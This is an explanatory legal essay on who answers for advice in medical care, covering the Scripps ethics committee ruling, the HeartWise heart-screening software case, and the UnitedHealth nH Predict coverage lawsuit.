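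On February 18, 2013, her nursing home sent her to Scripps Memorial Hospital. The home's medical director expected her to die within days. Donald Ritt, a palliative care doctor at Scripps, entered a do-not-resuscitate order that day. He did not tell Christopher about the order, though he later said he had explained that CPR would make her suffer and that doctors could not provide such care. The next day doctors cleared her to return to the nursing home, but Ritt put the move on hold because the home would not take her as a full-code patient.

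The hospital's Appropriate Care Committee met at her bedside on February 20. Its members were Gustavo Lugo, who was treating her, and four volunteer doctors, including Shawn Evans, the hospital's chief of staff. They recommended oxygen, intravenous fluids and pain relief, and did not object to tube feeding. They advised against CPR, intubation and defibrillation, which they thought would be ineffective. Members then told Christopher that doctors could not begin ineffective care. He replied that he understood she was about to die but would not endorse anything contrary to her directive, and he asked for a transfer. Nobody attempted CPR when she died the next afternoon, an hour and a half before the nursing home was due to take her back.

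Her estate and three children sued the hospital and nine medical professionals for negligence, wrongful death, elder abuse, misrepresentation and breaches of California's Health Care Decisions Law. The judge ruled for all the defendants without a trial. The appeal court agreed, except on about $6,000 in expert fees. Its ruling on duty covered Evans and the other three volunteers, but not Lugo, who was a treating doctor and had to rely on other defences.

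### Four earlier cases without a duty

In California, a doctor's duty of care to a patient begins with a physician-patient relationship. The court cited four cases in which judges had found no such relationship, because the doctor did not "affirmatively treat or directly advise the patient":

- *Rainer v. Grossman* (1973): a professor of medicine, during a lecture, recommended surgery for the patient of a doctor who was attending.
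- *Keene v. Wiggins* (1977): a doctor examined an injured worker in order to rate the injury for the employer's insurer.
- *Clarke v. Hoek* (1985): a doctor observed an operation as a proctor, to evaluate the surgeon's competence.
- *Felton v. Schaeffer* (1991): doctors examined someone solely for a pre-employment physical.

The court conceded that the committee's work was not identical to any of these. It said the critical question was the nature of the relationship and contact between doctor and patient. The Scripps members had read Alexander's records, considered her doctors' impressions and observed her to make recommendations that her doctors "could accept or reject". The court found that this was not enough to create a doctor-patient relationship. It also reasoned, on policy grounds, that such committees provide an independent review when a doctor refuses to follow a patient's instructions,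 and that liability would discourage doctors from volunteering for them.

*Rainer* is the closest of the four, because the professor's opinion was about how to treat the patient. In the other three cases, the doctor was serving an insurer, an employer or the people assessing a surgeon. The lawyers for Scripps and the committee members relied on *Rainer* in Higgs Fletcher & Mack's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2016). By their account, the attending doctor had shown the professor the patient's X-rays and described her history, and she later alleged that the operation was unnecessary. The court held that the professor was entitled to assume the doctors at his lecture would rely on their own final opinions. But he was teaching, and he knew only what a colleague had shown and told him. The Scripps committee had its patient's chart, met beside her bed and existed to influence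 the care of patients like her.

The words "directly advise the patient" raise a further difficulty. Alexander could barely speak, and she had chosen Christopher to decide for her. Committee members discussed her condition with him and told him what care they considered appropriate, which looks a good deal like advising the patient through her agent. In considering duty, the court addressed the bedside meeting but not this conversation. It could have answered that the members were only explaining advice they had given to her doctors, and that Christopher rejected it anyway.

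Pope writes in *When the Surrogate Sues the Ethics Committee* (2023), a post on his Medical Futility blog, that advisers' duty to a patient typically depends on whether the consultation was formal or an informal chat between colleagues. A formal consultation creates a treatment relationship, so the patient can sue the committee for malpractice, but must still prove the claim. One sign of a formal consultation is that the advisers see the patient's chart. By that test, the Scripps members probably did owe Alexander a duty.

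The physician-patient test also fits some committees better than others. All five Scripps members were doctors, and they were judging whether treatment would work. Horvitz & Levy, in *Hospital ethics committee entitled to immunity* (2026), call the group an ethics committee, and it did review a disputed treatment decision. But according to the defence lawyers' own account, the group planned to obtain a separate ethics consultation as soon as possible, and Alexander died the next day. Many ethics committees include a social worker or a chaplain, who cannot have a physician-patient relationship, so a court would need another basis for deciding whether they owe a duty.

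### Could her doctors refuse the advice?

Formally, the treating doctors could reject the committee's recommendation. Ayana Boyd-King, one of the volunteers, testified that they "can go with our recommendation or not". The family offered no contrary evidence, so the court had little reason to doubt her testimony.

At least one doctor felt free to give less treatment than the committee advised, a fact that supports her but that the court did not use. Preeti Mehta, another doctor treating Alexander, saw her on the day of the meeting and noted that the committee had already given its view. The committee had recommended intravenous fluids and, according to its lawyers, continued tube feeding. Mehta withheld the fluids because Alexander was retaining too much fluid, and she reduced the feeding because she thought it might be causing pain.

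Probably no doctor felt free to give more. According to the defence lawyers, the members unanimously believed that CPR and similar measures would be unethical. The chief of staff wrote the committee's note in the patient's file, so a doctor who then attempted CPR would have been defying senior colleagues on a question of professional ethics. The members testified that the treating doctors were free to choose, but they told Christopher that doctors could not provide the care he wanted. The court cited that statement as evidence of the members' good faith but did not consider whether it made their advice less optional.

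The court's response to the misrepresentation claim is also in some tension with its reasoning on duty. The family said the committee had wrongly assured Christopher that his mother would receive pain relief, fluids and nutrition. The court said there was no evidence that the members lacked reasonable grounds for this assurance, or that her doctors would not follow the recommendations. The members could therefore expect her doctors to follow their advice, yet they owed her no duty partly because her doctors could reject it. Both can be true, but harm is easier to foresee when doctors are likely to follow the advice, and that is often an argument for recognising a duty.

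The best argument for the members is that their advice probably changed very little. Ritt had entered the do-not-resuscitate order two days before they met, and Lugo, the oncologist and the emergency doctor had all advised against CPR. These facts make it hard to blame the committee for the decision, but they also weaken the court's description of the committee as an independent review. Lugo was already on one side of the dispute he was reviewing, which Texas law would not have allowed, and Ritt had discussed the case with Evans before the committee met.

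The advice was hardly optional for Christopher. He refused to agree with it, but the do-not-resuscitate order stayed in place. His remaining option was a transfer, but his mother died before one could be arranged. He testified that a hospital administrator had offered to talk to Evans about following the directive, which he took to mean that the committee's recommendation would change. He evidently thought the committee's view would settle the matter.

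### The immunity in section 4740

The no-duty ruling did not settle the family's claims under the Health Care Decisions Law, because those claims were based on duties in that statute. Under the law, a provider or institution that intentionally breaks certain rules owes the injured person $2,500 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees.

The law generally protects a patient's right to control treatment, but section 4735 of the Probate Code lets providers decline "medically ineffective" care. An official comment defines this as treatment that would not offer the patient any significant benefit. Under section 4736, a provider who declines must promptly tell the patient or the patient's representative, make reasonable efforts to help transfer the patient, and continue care in the meantime.

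Section 4740 then gives providers and institutions immunity from civil liability, criminal liability and professional discipline for "any actions in compliance with" the law, if they act "in good faith and in accordance with generally accepted health care standards". The court decided that good faith and accepted standards were enough, even for someone who had violated parts of the statute. The family had argued that compliance with the law was a third condition, so nobody could be immune for breaking the law's own rules. The court reasoned that a defendant who had complied strictly with the law would not need immunity, so the family's reading would make the protection meaningless.

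That argument seems hasty. A doctor who complies with the Health Care Decisions Law by refusing useless CPR can still face a negligence suit, a prosecution or a complaint to the licensing board. The family's reading of section 4740 would still protect the doctor from all three. The court's reading gives the words "in compliance with" little effect. It does keep a doctor who acts honestly and competently from losing protection over a missing entry in the patient's record. But the statute allows damages only for intentional violations, so the doctor already has some protection in that case.

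The court readily found both conditions met on this evidence. The defence experts said that the defendants had aimed to provide only beneficial care without causing more suffering. The court treated this as equivalent to saying they had acted in good faith, though the experts never used that phrase. The family had no evidence of a dishonest purpose. The court equated accepted standards with the standard of care and relied on the same experts. It held that the immunity covered alleged failures to communicate decisions, to record whether Alexander could decide for herself, and to meet the duties that follow a refusal. The immunity also covered the claim that doctors had pressed Christopher to change her instructions.

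This second condition makes the immunity narrower than Maryland's. It also makes section 4740 nearly redundant as a defence to ordinary negligence, because a defendant who met the standard of care was not negligent.

The court held that the trial judge should not have found immunity on one point, because the experts disagreed about it. The statute requires a "supervising" provider who knows of a written advance directive to request a copy. A defence expert thought Ritt had no need to, since Alexander's chart contained the form asking for full-code treatment. The family's expert, Laurence Boggeln, thought a doctor should request the directive anyway. The committee's members still won because none of them had taken primary responsibility for Alexander's care, so none was a supervising provider. Ritt won because nothing suggested that he had broken the rule intentionally. Section 4740 might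 not have ended the family's other statutory claims before trial if the family had produced equally usable expert evidence on them.

### Why the negligence claims failed anyway

Even if the committee members had owed Alexander a duty, the family would have lost on causation. Boggeln stated that the defendants' failures had contributed to her death and that the treatment she requested would have prolonged and improved her life. The court called his treatment of causation the "fatal flaw" in his evidence. In his first declaration he did not mention Alexander's advanced cancer. He relied on a box that a vocational nurse at the nursing home had ticked, apparently by mistake, indicating that Alexander had no condition likely to kill her within six months. In later declarations he acknowledged the cancer but said only that cancer patients can receive CPR. He did not address the defence evidence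 that the cancer had spread to her ribs and that chest compressions would probably have crushed them.

The court therefore did not need to rule on duty to decide the case. The ruling looks more harmless than it is because Alexander was dying whatever the committee said. Another committee might confuse two patients' scans and recommend withdrawing a ventilator from someone who would have recovered. The same reasoning would protect its members if they had only reviewed records, observed the patient and made recommendations. The family would have to sue the treating doctor or the hospital, and the doctor could point out that several colleagues had agreed.

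Alexander's pain relief shows another way that nobody may answer for a possible lapse. On February 20 her doctors had ordered hydromorphone, a strong opioid, every two hours as needed. She received a dose at 2:02 p.m. and the next at 11:47 p.m., although Mehta had seen her in pain at 4:00 p.m. She was also wearing a patch that released another opioid, and the defence maintained that nurses had assessed her pain throughout. Boggeln blamed the committee, the treating doctors and two doctors who had no part in her care that day. But the committee had recommended pain medication and the treating doctors had ordered it. The court observed that the family had not sued any nurse who gave the medication, or argued that the hospital was responsible for its nurses. The outcome had little to do with the committee's advisory status, because the family had not made a case against the people most likely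 to be responsible for the delay.

### McCurry v. Singh and an Arizona alternative

The court did not at first publish the *Alexander* opinion, and in California litigants generally cannot cite an unpublished opinion as precedent. Less than a month later, in response to requests, the court published parts of it, including those on the committee's duty and section 4740.

In *McCurry v. Singh* (2024), the California Court of Appeal in Sacramento relied on the published part about duty. Carol McCurry arrived at a hospital short of breath, and the emergency doctor came to believe that she was having a heart attack and needed a procedure his hospital could not perform. He called Inder Singh, the on-call heart specialist at another hospital. Singh at first agreed that she needed the procedure, but after hearing more about her condition he decided that she was not a candidate for it. An intensive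 care doctor then declined to accept her because the transfer would not get her any treatment that the first hospital lacked. The intensive care doctor changed his mind that evening, but she died waiting to be moved.

The court held that Singh owed her no duty because he had never treated her or taken responsibility for her care. It summarised *Alexander* at some length but left out the argument about discouraging volunteers. It thus applied the rule to a specialist who was on call for his hospital, with no committee involved. However, the court noted that Singh had not advised McCurry "or her physicians", which may help future plaintiffs because committees do advise a patient's physicians.

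McCurry's children relied on an Arizona case, *Diggs v. Arizona Cardiologists* (2000). An emergency doctor thought a woman with chest pain had an inflammation around the heart. He was not trained to read one of her heart scans, so he consulted a cardiologist. The cardiologist knew that a computer's interpretation of another test indicated a heart attack, but he agreed that she could go home. She died three hours later. The Arizona court held that the cardiologist owed her a duty even though he had no contract with her, because he was best placed to correct the mistake and had volunteered his expertise knowing that the other doctor would rely on it. The California judges declined to follow *Diggs* because in their state the duty comes from the doctor-patient relationship, not from general policy considerations like these.

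The Arizona approach seems better suited to advisers because it depends on who knew what and who relied on whom. It would not necessarily have helped the Alexanders, because their mother's doctors were qualified to judge whether CPR would work and had decided before they consulted the committee. But a committee could be liable under it if its advice persuaded an uncertain doctor to stop treatment, or if its members had expertise that the doctor lacked. Advice matters most in those cases, and the California rule does not distinguish them from others.

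### Would lawsuits drive volunteers away?

The court cited no evidence that liability would discourage doctors from serving on committees. The worry is reasonable, because members volunteer their time on difficult cases and defending even a hopeless claim is unpleasant. The *Alexander* suit lasted about four years, and committee members had to give depositions. But such suits appear to be uncommon. Sontag, in *Are clinical ethics consultants in danger?*, found that more than ten years passed between a suit against a hospital ethics committee and the next suit to name an ethics adviser, in 2000. That suit followed the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old in a gene transfer experiment, and named the bioethicist Arthur Caplan along with the researchers. The parties settled, so no court decided whether Caplan owed Gelsinger a duty. Lawyers also told Kusterbeck, for the newsletter *Medical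 Ethics Advisor*, that patients rarely name ethicists in malpractice suits.

*Bouvia v. Glenchur*, an unreported California case from the 1980s, is of little help in determining committee members' duties. Elizabeth Bouvia was a 28-year-old quadriplegic whose doctors fed her through a nasal tube against her will. In *Bouvia v. Superior Court (Glenchur)* (1986), the California Court of Appeal ordered them to remove it. The defendants listed in the reported opinion include the hospital, its medical director, a staff doctor, two administrators and the county, but no ethics committee. The ruling concerned a competent patient's right to refuse treatment.

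Most American hospitals had committees well before *Alexander*, when members had no such ruling in California to rely on. This suggests that fear of liability was not strong enough to stop committees from forming, although the scarcity of lawsuits may be part of the reason. Hospitals can also reassure volunteers while preserving patients' claims. Staubach (1989), in *What legal protection should a hospital provide, if any*, advised hospitals to seek statutory protection for committee members, promise to cover their losses, and buy insurance. The last two measures would have met much of the court's concern, because members would be unlikely to pay personally for careless advice. An injured patient would still have someone to sue.

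## Sampson v. HeartWise and the death of a screened patient

In Alabama, a software company argued that a patient's doctors had the last word, much like the argument that freed the *Scripps* committee members from a duty of care. A clinic had used the company's program to screen Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a heart defect, and the program classed his heart ultrasound as "normal". Seventeen days after hearing his results, he died of a congenital heart condition. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court, in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, decided which claims his widow, Alicia, could pursue. The company defeated the negligence claim, largely because of how Alicia had pleaded it, and lawyers and journalists often cite the case as a win for the company. But the court also sent a fraud claim over the company's advertising back to the trial judge.

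### From the clinic to Texas and back

Joshua's father died in December 2014, aged 56, of right ventricular dysplasia, and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. Joshua's sister, a nurse, recommended a clinic in Albertville called Isaac Health, which belonged to two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. The clinic licensed a heart-screening program from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas, and people knew it as a HeartWise clinic. Joshua's data took the following route:

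1. On August 21, 2015, clinic staff gave him the full battery of tests. They included an EKG, which records the heart's electrical activity, and a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.
2. The clinic's ultrasound technician took measurements, and the clinic sent these numbers to Austin with his other results. Saylor did not believe that the images went with them.
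3. HeartWise staff entered the numbers into the company's software. It compared them with protocols that Jay Cohn had developed at the University of Minnesota, and labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.
4. The report went back to the clinic, where Saylor reviewed its findings. On September 18 a nurse practitioner discussed it with Joshua and his mother, Michelle.

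Michelle testified that the nurse practitioner advised him to lose weight, exercise and give up tobacco, but essentially gave him a clean bill of health. When he asked whether he could go on and live his life, the nurse practitioner said yes. On October 5 he collapsed while working on a construction project at home and died that day. A private autopsy found that hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, had fatally disturbed his heart's rhythm. His father had a different condition.

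Saylor testified that "no one interpreted the [ultrasound] film" before Joshua died. The technician must have looked at the images to measure them, but nobody read them for signs of disease. A "normal" ultrasound result therefore meant only that some measurements fell within the protocol's limits. Saylor had read the EKG himself, and the report listed that result as "normal" too, noting that a medical provider had interpreted it. A patient would have seen two normal results and might not have realised that a doctor had interpreted only one of them.

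The ultrasound was also poorly suited to the family's question, because it covered only the left ventricle and his father's defect was in the right. Jared Ellis, a family doctor who testified for Alicia, doubted that patients would understand this limitation.

HeartWise used fixed protocols, not machine learning. Anyone with Joshua's measurements and the protocols could, in principle, have checked by hand whether "normal" was the correct output.

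### Why the negligence claim against HeartWise failed

Alicia sued HeartWise, the clinic and both doctors in 2017. Alabama treats wrongful death as a single claim that can rest on several theories, and hers rested on negligence and fraud. The state allows only punitive damages for wrongful death, so any award would punish a wrongdoer rather than compensate the family for its loss.

HeartWise replied that it owed Joshua no duty to diagnose or treat him. Under its licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The company compared its program to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets.

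Alicia relied on *Lance, Inc. v. Ramanauskas* (1999), in which a vending machine at a motel electrocuted a child. The Alabama court held that a company that takes on a duty in a contract can also owe that duty to people outside the contract if breaking it could foreseeably injure them. She argued that HeartWise knew the clinic would rely on its reports, so it owed patients a duty to get those reports right.

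Justice Mendheim, who wrote the main opinion, agreed that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. But HeartWise had agreed only to supply the software, enter the data correctly and send back the report. The doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists. Alicia's complaint accused HeartWise of misinterpreting the EKG and the ultrasound, failing to diagnose Joshua's condition and failing to refer him to a cardiologist. She did not allege that HeartWise had entered data incorrectly or that the protocols were inaccurate.

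The final-decision clause was part of a division of labour. The court used the licence to work out what HeartWise had undertaken to do. It did not treat the clause as a waiver of the rights of Joshua, who was not a party to the licence. On that reasoning, a final-decision clause gives a developer little protection against mistakes in its own share of the work.

Alicia's claim would have failed on the evidence anyway. Ellis criticised HeartWise for calling its program comprehensive, but he never testified that the report should have flagged a problem. Her other expert, the cardiologist Joseph Salloum, said the program was built for people in their fifties and compared using it on Joshua to screening ten-year-olds for Alzheimer's disease. He blamed the clinic for enrolling Joshua and said more than once that he was not criticising HeartWise. On appeal, Alicia argued that HeartWise had designed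 the program negligently by choosing inadequate tests. She had not alleged this in her complaint, and neither expert had supported it.

The court's last reason has attracted less attention. Alabama has a special statute for claims about medical care, and both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a health care provider under it. Since Alicia was complaining about diagnosis and treatment, the court concluded that the nature of her allegations ruled out holding HeartWise at fault. Future plaintiffs who say that a program misdiagnosed a patient could lose for the same reason, because they are describing medical care and the company that sold the program is not legally a health care provider. It would be odd if a company that diagnosed patients were safer from suit than a doctor who diagnosed them badly. Plaintiffs can probably avoid this problem by alleging that the software was faulty rather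 than that the medical care was.

### The claims that survived

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, gives the usual summary, which is that the developer wasn't held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The article links to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, where a short synopsis above the opinion lists the claims that survived. Black is more careful and confines the no-duty ruling to interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The full result was:

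| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Fails | Returns to the trial court |
| Isaac Health | Returns to the trial court | Fails |
| Nixon and Saylor | Returns to the trial court | Alicia made no such claim |

According to Alicia's complaint, HeartWise had advertised a "360-degree view" of a person's health and the ability to detect heart attacks, strokes and conditions with hidden symptoms. In a brochure, the company promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". In court, HeartWise described the same product as "a screening program, not a diagnostic program". Alabama law treats even an innocent misstatement as fraud if another person acts on it, so Alicia did not have to prove that anyone had lied.

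Michelle had to show that Joshua relied on the advertising. She testified that the family had probably looked at HeartWise's website together before booking, but conceded that she did not know what Joshua had read there and that he would have gone on his sister's recommendation. The majority thought a fair-minded person could still find that the website had helped persuade him. A dissenting justice pointed to the clinic's intake form, on which Joshua named his sister as his source and left the internet box unmarked. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because it rested on a sign and brochures in the waiting room, and no evidence suggested that he would have left if they had not been there.

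The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or whether it caused Joshua's death, because HeartWise had not raised those points before the trial judge. Both would matter at a trial. To prove causation, Alicia would probably need to show that, without the advertising, Joshua would have had a fuller examination that would have found his condition in time.

The negligence claims against the clinic and doctors survived for a procedural reason. These defendants had asked the trial judge to dismiss only the fraud claim, but he dismissed everything four days before the trial date. The Supreme Court reversed his dismissal of the negligence claims without considering whether the doctors had been careless. Chief Justice Parker dissented on this point because Alicia had never asked the judge to correct his mistake.

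*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024), the best-known survey of such cases, describes the case differently. It attributes the survival of the claims against the doctors to an allegation that they should have scrutinised an erroneous software recommendation, and it omits the fraud claim. The court did not endorse that theory, and nobody had shown that the software's output was wrong by its own protocols. Given Salloum's testimony, Alicia's case against the clinic still looks stronger than her case against HeartWise, but the EKG is a weak point. Ellis thought it could be interpreted as normal, while Salloum thought it was too poor to interpret.

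Nobody appears to have reported a trial, verdict or settlement since the case went back, so it is unclear whether anyone has answered for Joshua's death.

### Faulty protocols and bad design

Mendheim listed accurate protocols among HeartWise's responsibilities. This was a passing remark, not a holding, but a future plaintiff could combine it with the vending-machine case. If a protocol set the limit for heart wall thickness too high, so that the software labelled diseased hearts "normal", the final-decision clause would be a weak defence. HeartWise itself compared the program to laboratory tests in its brief, and a laboratory that printed the wrong normal range could hardly blame doctors for relying on it.

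Salloum's testimony also suggests a design claim, although he did not make one himself. A program built for people in their fifties produced a reassuring report from a 29-year-old's data. A plaintiff could argue that it should have rejected him or printed a warning. HeartWise might answer that choosing suitable patients is the doctor's job, and that under the learned intermediary rule a warning to the clinic would have been enough. The second argument would be harder to make because HeartWise advertised directly to patients and its reports went to them as well as to their doctors.

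Six months before *Sampson*, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had allowed a similar design claim in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022). A surgeon wanted staff to monitor Michael Taylor's blood oxygen continuously after an operation. She chose "once" and "daily" from dropdown menus in the hospital's ordering software, which defaulted to a check at 10:00 each day (Boranian, 2022). Taylor did not get continuous monitoring and suffered brain damage. His grandmother sued Cerner, the software's developer, for negligence.

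The software had displayed the 10:00 time when it confirmed the order, so the surgeon could have noticed the problem. The trial judge ruled for Cerner, but the appeals court reversed two to one. *Oracle Cerner ordered to stand trial in brain damage lawsuit*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the majority's view that a jury could reasonably find two design defects. The majority added that Virginia law allows an injury to have more than one proximate cause, so a human mistake did not automatically excuse the developer. The opinion is unpublished and does not bind later courts, but *Lowe* had two things the Alabama case lacked, a challenge to the software itself and experts who could say what standard it had failed to meet.

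A plaintiff may not always need a software expert. In *Skounakis v. Sotillo*, a 2018 New Jersey case that Weiss (2018) describes, a woman died after her doctor prescribed an unusual combination of two weight-loss drugs. Her husband sued the doctor and the company whose software had allegedly endorsed the combination. The trial judge excluded his medical expert and dismissed both claims. The appeals court reversed. In a passage Weiss quotes, it said the expert did not need to offer insight into the software's details because he was discussing only whether the drugs were appropriate.

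That approach works when the output is itself bad medical advice. It would have helped Alicia less, because "normal" might have correctly described the measurements and still been a disastrous thing to tell Joshua.

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside health care. The medical cases fell into three groups: faults in software that manages care or resources, doctors' use of software in treatment decisions, and malfunctions of software inside devices. Plaintiffs struggled when they could show that software had made an error but not how or why.

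By that standard, Alicia had an unusually easy program to examine. Fixed protocols can be written down and compared with medical guidelines, and an age limit is a simple example of a safer design. A plaintiff would find it much harder to examine a model that has learned from millions of records, or to identify a safer design for it. Mello and Guha also found that courts did not seem to distinguish AI from traditional software, so a ruling about fixed cut-offs could shape cases about machine learning.

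Alicia did not bring a product liability claim either, so the Alabama court did not have to decide whether the program was a product. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, argue that software regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration seems to have the status of a medical product. Lanphear (2026), in *AI Enters the Exam Room*, finds that courts use several tests. Some ask whether each allegedly defective feature resembles a physical product, while others consider the app as a whole. A federal judge in Florida took the second approach in 2024 and treated the dating app Grindr as a product, partly because its maker had mass-marketed it for profit. HeartWise's program might also count as a product under that approach.

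In a January 2026 review, the defence lawyer Eric Alexander (2026) found that litigation had increased since early 2023, but that the relatively few decisions had not produced a consensus. One later ruling was more forgiving about pleading than *Sampson*. According to *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (Mealey's, 2026), a man blamed his injury on a malfunctioning surgical guidance system but did not cite Mississippi's product liability statute. The judge dismissed some of his claims but held that this omission was not fatal and let him amend. Alicia's omission was more serious because she had left out the factual allegation as well as the legal label, and she raised the issue only on appeal, about five years after she had sued.

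### Reports that no doctor checks

A final-decision clause gives someone the authority to decide, but that person may never use it. The doctors in *Scripps* had formed their own view of resuscitation before the committee met. At Isaac Health, nobody had formed a view of the ultrasound images, so the software's label was the only interpretation available. HeartWise's comparison with an X-ray fails here because an X-ray that nobody has read doesn't label the patient healthy.

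Under the Alabama court's approach, a claim about unread images belongs against the doctors. That seems fair when they had the images and could have looked at them. It is less fair when a program gives a doctor only its conclusion, or when a hospital leaves no time for checking. Reassuring results are a particular problem because they give a busy doctor no reason to look further.

Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, imagines a more extreme case. A hospital program scans records every 15 minutes and alerts nurses to signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sends no alert about Mr. Park, whose vital signs were already unusual because of other illnesses and recent surgery. By the time his nurse notices his decline, it is too late to save him. The nurse had the final decision over his care but had received no recommendation to reject. Mello treats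 it as an open question whether developers owe patients a duty when a human makes the final decision.

At least one judge has refused to accept a nominal human decision, though in an insurance dispute. Law360 reports that a California federal judge ruled against the insurer Cigna over its use of an algorithm to decide whether care was medically necessary, with a medical director merely pushing the button. The judge found that this conflicted with the wording of the insurance plan and was an abuse of discretion. Joshua had no comparable document guaranteeing that a doctor would read his scan.

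### What a licence can and cannot shift

HeartWise's licence left decisions to the clinic, but it also had HeartWise help manage the clinic's day-to-day business, including the processing of patient reports. HeartWise had selected the tests and supplied the advertising, and the clinic was known by HeartWise's name. A court that considered the whole relationship might have thought HeartWise had taken on more responsibility than a distant software vendor would. The main opinion quoted the management clause but relied on the narrower list of tasks.

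Mello and Guha think hospitals are in a strong position to bargain for better terms, because many developers are competing for their contracts and their patients' data. They recommend clauses under which the developer pays for errors in a model's output and the hospital pays for misuse or poor deployment. Mello also advises buyers to insist that the developer carry adequate insurance and waive the disclaimers in its terms of use. A clinic owned by two family doctors may have less leverage than a hospital chain.

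Such clauses decide whether the developer or the hospital bears the cost, but the patient still has to win a case against one of them. If the patient can sue only the doctor, as under Alicia's negligence theory, the doctor's side might later use the clause to recover the money from the developer. Without one, it may have to bear the whole loss. A commentator quoted by AJMC (2026) described this as the usual position, in which software companies have little exposure and practitioners are left "holding the bag".

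Companies that deal directly with patients can put disclaimers in their terms of use, but Lanphear doubts that these will always work. Courts have been sceptical when a company warns users against relying on a product whose design encourages it. A disclaimer may also be less effective if the software contradicts it when a user asks whether it is giving medical advice. HeartWise's licence and advertising were similarly inconsistent, and only the advertising was addressed to patients.

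## The UnitedHealth lawsuit over the nH Predict tool

HeartWise defended itself with a clause that left medical decisions to the clinic's doctors. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, similarly assured its customers that clinical staff and physicians would decide on their care. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families are suing the company in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it broke this promise by letting a program called nH Predict in effect decide when to stop paying for nursing care. The company denies the allegation, and no court has yet decided who is right.

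The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, mostly to older people. Their claims concern post-acute care, which patients receive after a hospital stay, often in a skilled nursing facility. Insurers usually make coverage decisions before this care begins or while it is under way, so a patient who loses coverage must go home or start paying.

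### How an estimate could end coverage

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid. The tool estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy and help at home they will need, how much function they may regain, and their risk of returning to hospital. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it does this by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

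UnitedHealth bought the tool's developer, naviHealth, in 2020 and renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's. Because one corporate group owns both the AI adviser and the insurer, UnitedHealth cannot blame an outside software vendor the way Joshua Sampson's clinic could.

By the company's account, a stay in a nursing facility proceeds as follows:

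1. nH Predict estimates the length of the stay.
2. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help set a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility.
3. On that date the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
4. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the patient, without relying on nH Predict, and decides whether coverage ends. Coordinators cannot deny coverage.

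A spokesperson had given a shorter version in Twin Cities Business' *UnitedHealth Group Used AI to Deny Coverage, Lawsuit Alleges*, calling the tool a "guide" that was "not used to make coverage determinations". Even on the company's account, the estimate can affect the outcome, because it influences when someone first asks whether coverage should stop. An early review does no harm if the medical director judges the case correctly, but it gives the company an earlier chance to make a mistake.

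The patients describe a much stricter system. Citing articles in the health news outlet STAT, they allege that UnitedHealth set targets for keeping nursing stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions. On a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. Coordinators would have had almost no discretion if the target applied to each patient, but more if it applied to the average across many patients. UnitedHealth Group denies both the target and the discipline in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

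If such a target existed, it could have shaped decisions without anyone breaking the rule that only physicians deny coverage. A coordinator would miss the target by approving extra days but might meet it by referring the case to a medical director. The physician would still make the final decision, but the coordinator, under pressure to match the tool, would have chosen which patients faced it. A doctor who rejects an ethics committee's advice may worry about a lawsuit, but the committee does not set the doctor's pay. An employer can tie pay, appraisals and dismissal to whether employees follow the adviser's output, and so penalize them for rejecting advice they are formally free to reject.

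### What happened to the patients

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth admits it covered his nursing care from July 1 to July 20 and then stopped. His family says he had received only about two and a half weeks of physical therapy, and his therapist was still noting paralysis or weakness. They appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died at the facility a year later.

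In May 2023, Jackie Martin, who had fractured his back, twice appealed UnitedHealth's notices ending his coverage. He won both times, but the company sent him a third. His estate says he did not appeal again because another denial seemed inevitable. He went home on May 19 and died four days later. The estate blames the denials for his death.

UnitedHealth admits that on July 24, 2023, it refused to authorise a nursing facility stay for William Hull after a cardiac arrest. He went home instead and, by his account, had a stroke four days later that paralysed his left side. He alleges that staff at a facility would probably have recognised the symptoms earlier.

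By September 2026, six of the eight patients in the case had died, although the complaint attributes only Martin's death to a denial. It is unclear whether nH Predict played any part in some of the cases. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using it for prior authorisation, meaning approval before care begins, in May 2023. That was two months before Hull's denial and six months before the company refused to authorise rehabilitation for Darlene Buckner, who had just had heart surgery. The company also says it does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, and Frank Perry first lost coverage at one of those. If these statements are true, the tool could not have contributed to those three denials.

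### The 90% reversal figure

The patients accuse UnitedHealth of using a model with a "90% error rate", based on their allegation that over 90% of denials are reversed, either on internal appeal or by an administrative law judge. They allege this "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. For refusals of prior authorisation, they put the figure at over 80%, citing a senator's statement at a 2023 hearing. UnitedHealth disputes that either figure describes its own denials and suggests that the first reflects the whole Medicare Advantage market.

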